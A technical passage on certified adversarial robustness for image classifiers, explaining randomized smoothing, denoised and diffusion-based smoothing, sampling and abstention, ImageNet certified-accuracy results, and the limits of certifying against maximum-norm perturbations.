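Detectors with mathematical guarantees perform almost exactly as the theorem predicts. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) had 37% at 8/255. At twice those perturbation sizes, the figures were 33% and 32%.

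### Randomised smoothing

Randomized smoothing, a version of transform-and-classify, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the manifold assumption. Unlike DDAD's risk bound, the guarantee covers every perturbation up to a stated size, so no future attack within that size can break it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its tightest form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

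Take any classifier f, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of the input x, and note the label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over all possible noise. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is more than ½, then g returns the same label for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

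The proof asks how badly f could behave. An attacker shifts the input by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the classifiers that give the top label to 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the top label after the shift is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to exactly 50%. Every other classifier does at least as well. The result can't be improved without knowing more about f, because the flat-boundary classifier really does fail just beyond R.

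The certificate guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so an input misclassified with high confidence also gets a large radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike accuracy measured under an attack.

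### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from random draws. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the top label and up to 100,000 more to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If 9,000 out of 10,000 draws give that label, the value is about 0.89, and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.61. If the value isn't above ½, the procedure abstains.

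Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all draws agree, the radius is at most 3.2σ with 10,000 draws and 3.8σ with 100,000. Larger radii therefore need more noise.

The defender can use far fewer draws when labeling an input without computing a radius. The system returns the top label if it leads by a statistically significant margin and otherwise abstains. It abstained on 12% of unattacked ImageNet images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000, all at σ = 0.25.

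An attacker can force abstention inside the certified radius by narrowing the margin of the vote. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a shift of a little over 0.4 can, in the worst case, make a system with 100 draws abstain half the time. The guarantee is therefore that the system will almost never return a different label, though it may return none. Meng and Chen's scoring rule counts a refusal on an attacked input as a success.

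### Denoising before the vote

An ordinary classifier handles noisy images badly, so p is low and the radius is small or zero. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier combined.

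In the plane example, the classifier's boundary is 0.19 from the clean input (0.6, 0). Smoothing alone doesn't move a straight boundary, so the certified radius is also 0.19. With σ = 0.5, about 65% of the noisy copies get the right label. If a denoiser first projects each copy perfectly onto the line, 88% get the right label and the certified radius is 0.6.

The denoiser has a much easier task here than in MagNet because it only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender has just added, not the adversarial perturbation. Salman and colleagues trained it to reproduce clean images and then to preserve the classifier's labels. On ImageNet, this raised an ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Without access to the classifier's gradients, they trained the denoiser with other networks and still reached 31%. A customer could therefore add the defence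 to a commercial image service.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaces the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model, without further training. The method picks the time step whose noise level matches σ, runs the model once to estimate the clean image, classifies the estimate, and repeats with new noise. DiffPure uses similar steps but provides no certificate.

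A single denoising step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the usual many-step process gives a sharper one but sometimes adds details that belong to another class. A deterministic sampler with 35 model evaluations did better than a single step on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy on denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0% at σ = 1.0. But a certificate requires thousands of draws, so using this sampler would make an already slow procedure 35 times slower.

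### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Even one denoising step leaves an error, because the output is the clean image plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes this error especially harmful and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images, so it is no longer an off-the-shelf classifier.

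| Certified accuracy at Euclidean radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The lead at 0.5 could easily be chance, but the lead at 1.5 is too large for that. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already reached 53.0% at 1.5 by adding a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model.

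Each figure also uses the best noise level for its radius, and a real system has to choose one level. Carlini and colleagues published the full results for their version:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 13.1% |

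The zeros follow from the sampling limit of 3.2σ. The same classifier has 88.6% clean accuracy without the defence, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by 6 to 29 points.

### Many model calls

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds with a ResNet-50 and no denoiser. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours and tries to predict the certified radius for new images with fewer calls to the classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, using an analytic approximation of how noise passes through the network.

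A diffusion model makes each draw far slower. Carlini and colleagues give a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 GPU in batches of 32. 10,000 draws would take about four hours if that is the time per draw, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch. A service that only needs labels can use 100 draws, but it will abstain more often.

### Small radii and the maximum norm

Within a Euclidean radius of 0.5, an attacker can change a single pixel value by half its range, or 1,000 values by 4 steps out of 255 each. But an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only a third of a step. Even at a radius of 3, where the best certified accuracy is 29%, the attacker can move each value by just under 2 steps.

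The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 in the maximum norm requires a Euclidean radius of 6.1. With 10,000 draws, σ would have to be at least 1.9, nearly twice the full range of a pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certify only 46.6% even at the smaller radius of 1.0.

Changing the kind of noise is unlikely to let randomized smoothing certify large images against maximum-norm changes. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that any noise that certifies a maximum-norm budget ε for every possible classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε·√d in nearly all pixels, where d is the number of values in the image. Larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information, as Cohen and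 colleagues point out, but noise this strong still hides the picture in a large image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise scales with dimension about as well as any other noise drawn independently for each pixel.

These results cover methods that use only the classifier's answers under noise, so a method that also uses its internal structure could do better. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still lists the conversion from Euclidean radii as the state of the art for smoothing in the maximum norm. Someone whose classifier has to withstand maximum-norm perturbations of 4/255 on ImageNet can't get a useful certificate this way and has to estimate robustness with adaptive attacks.
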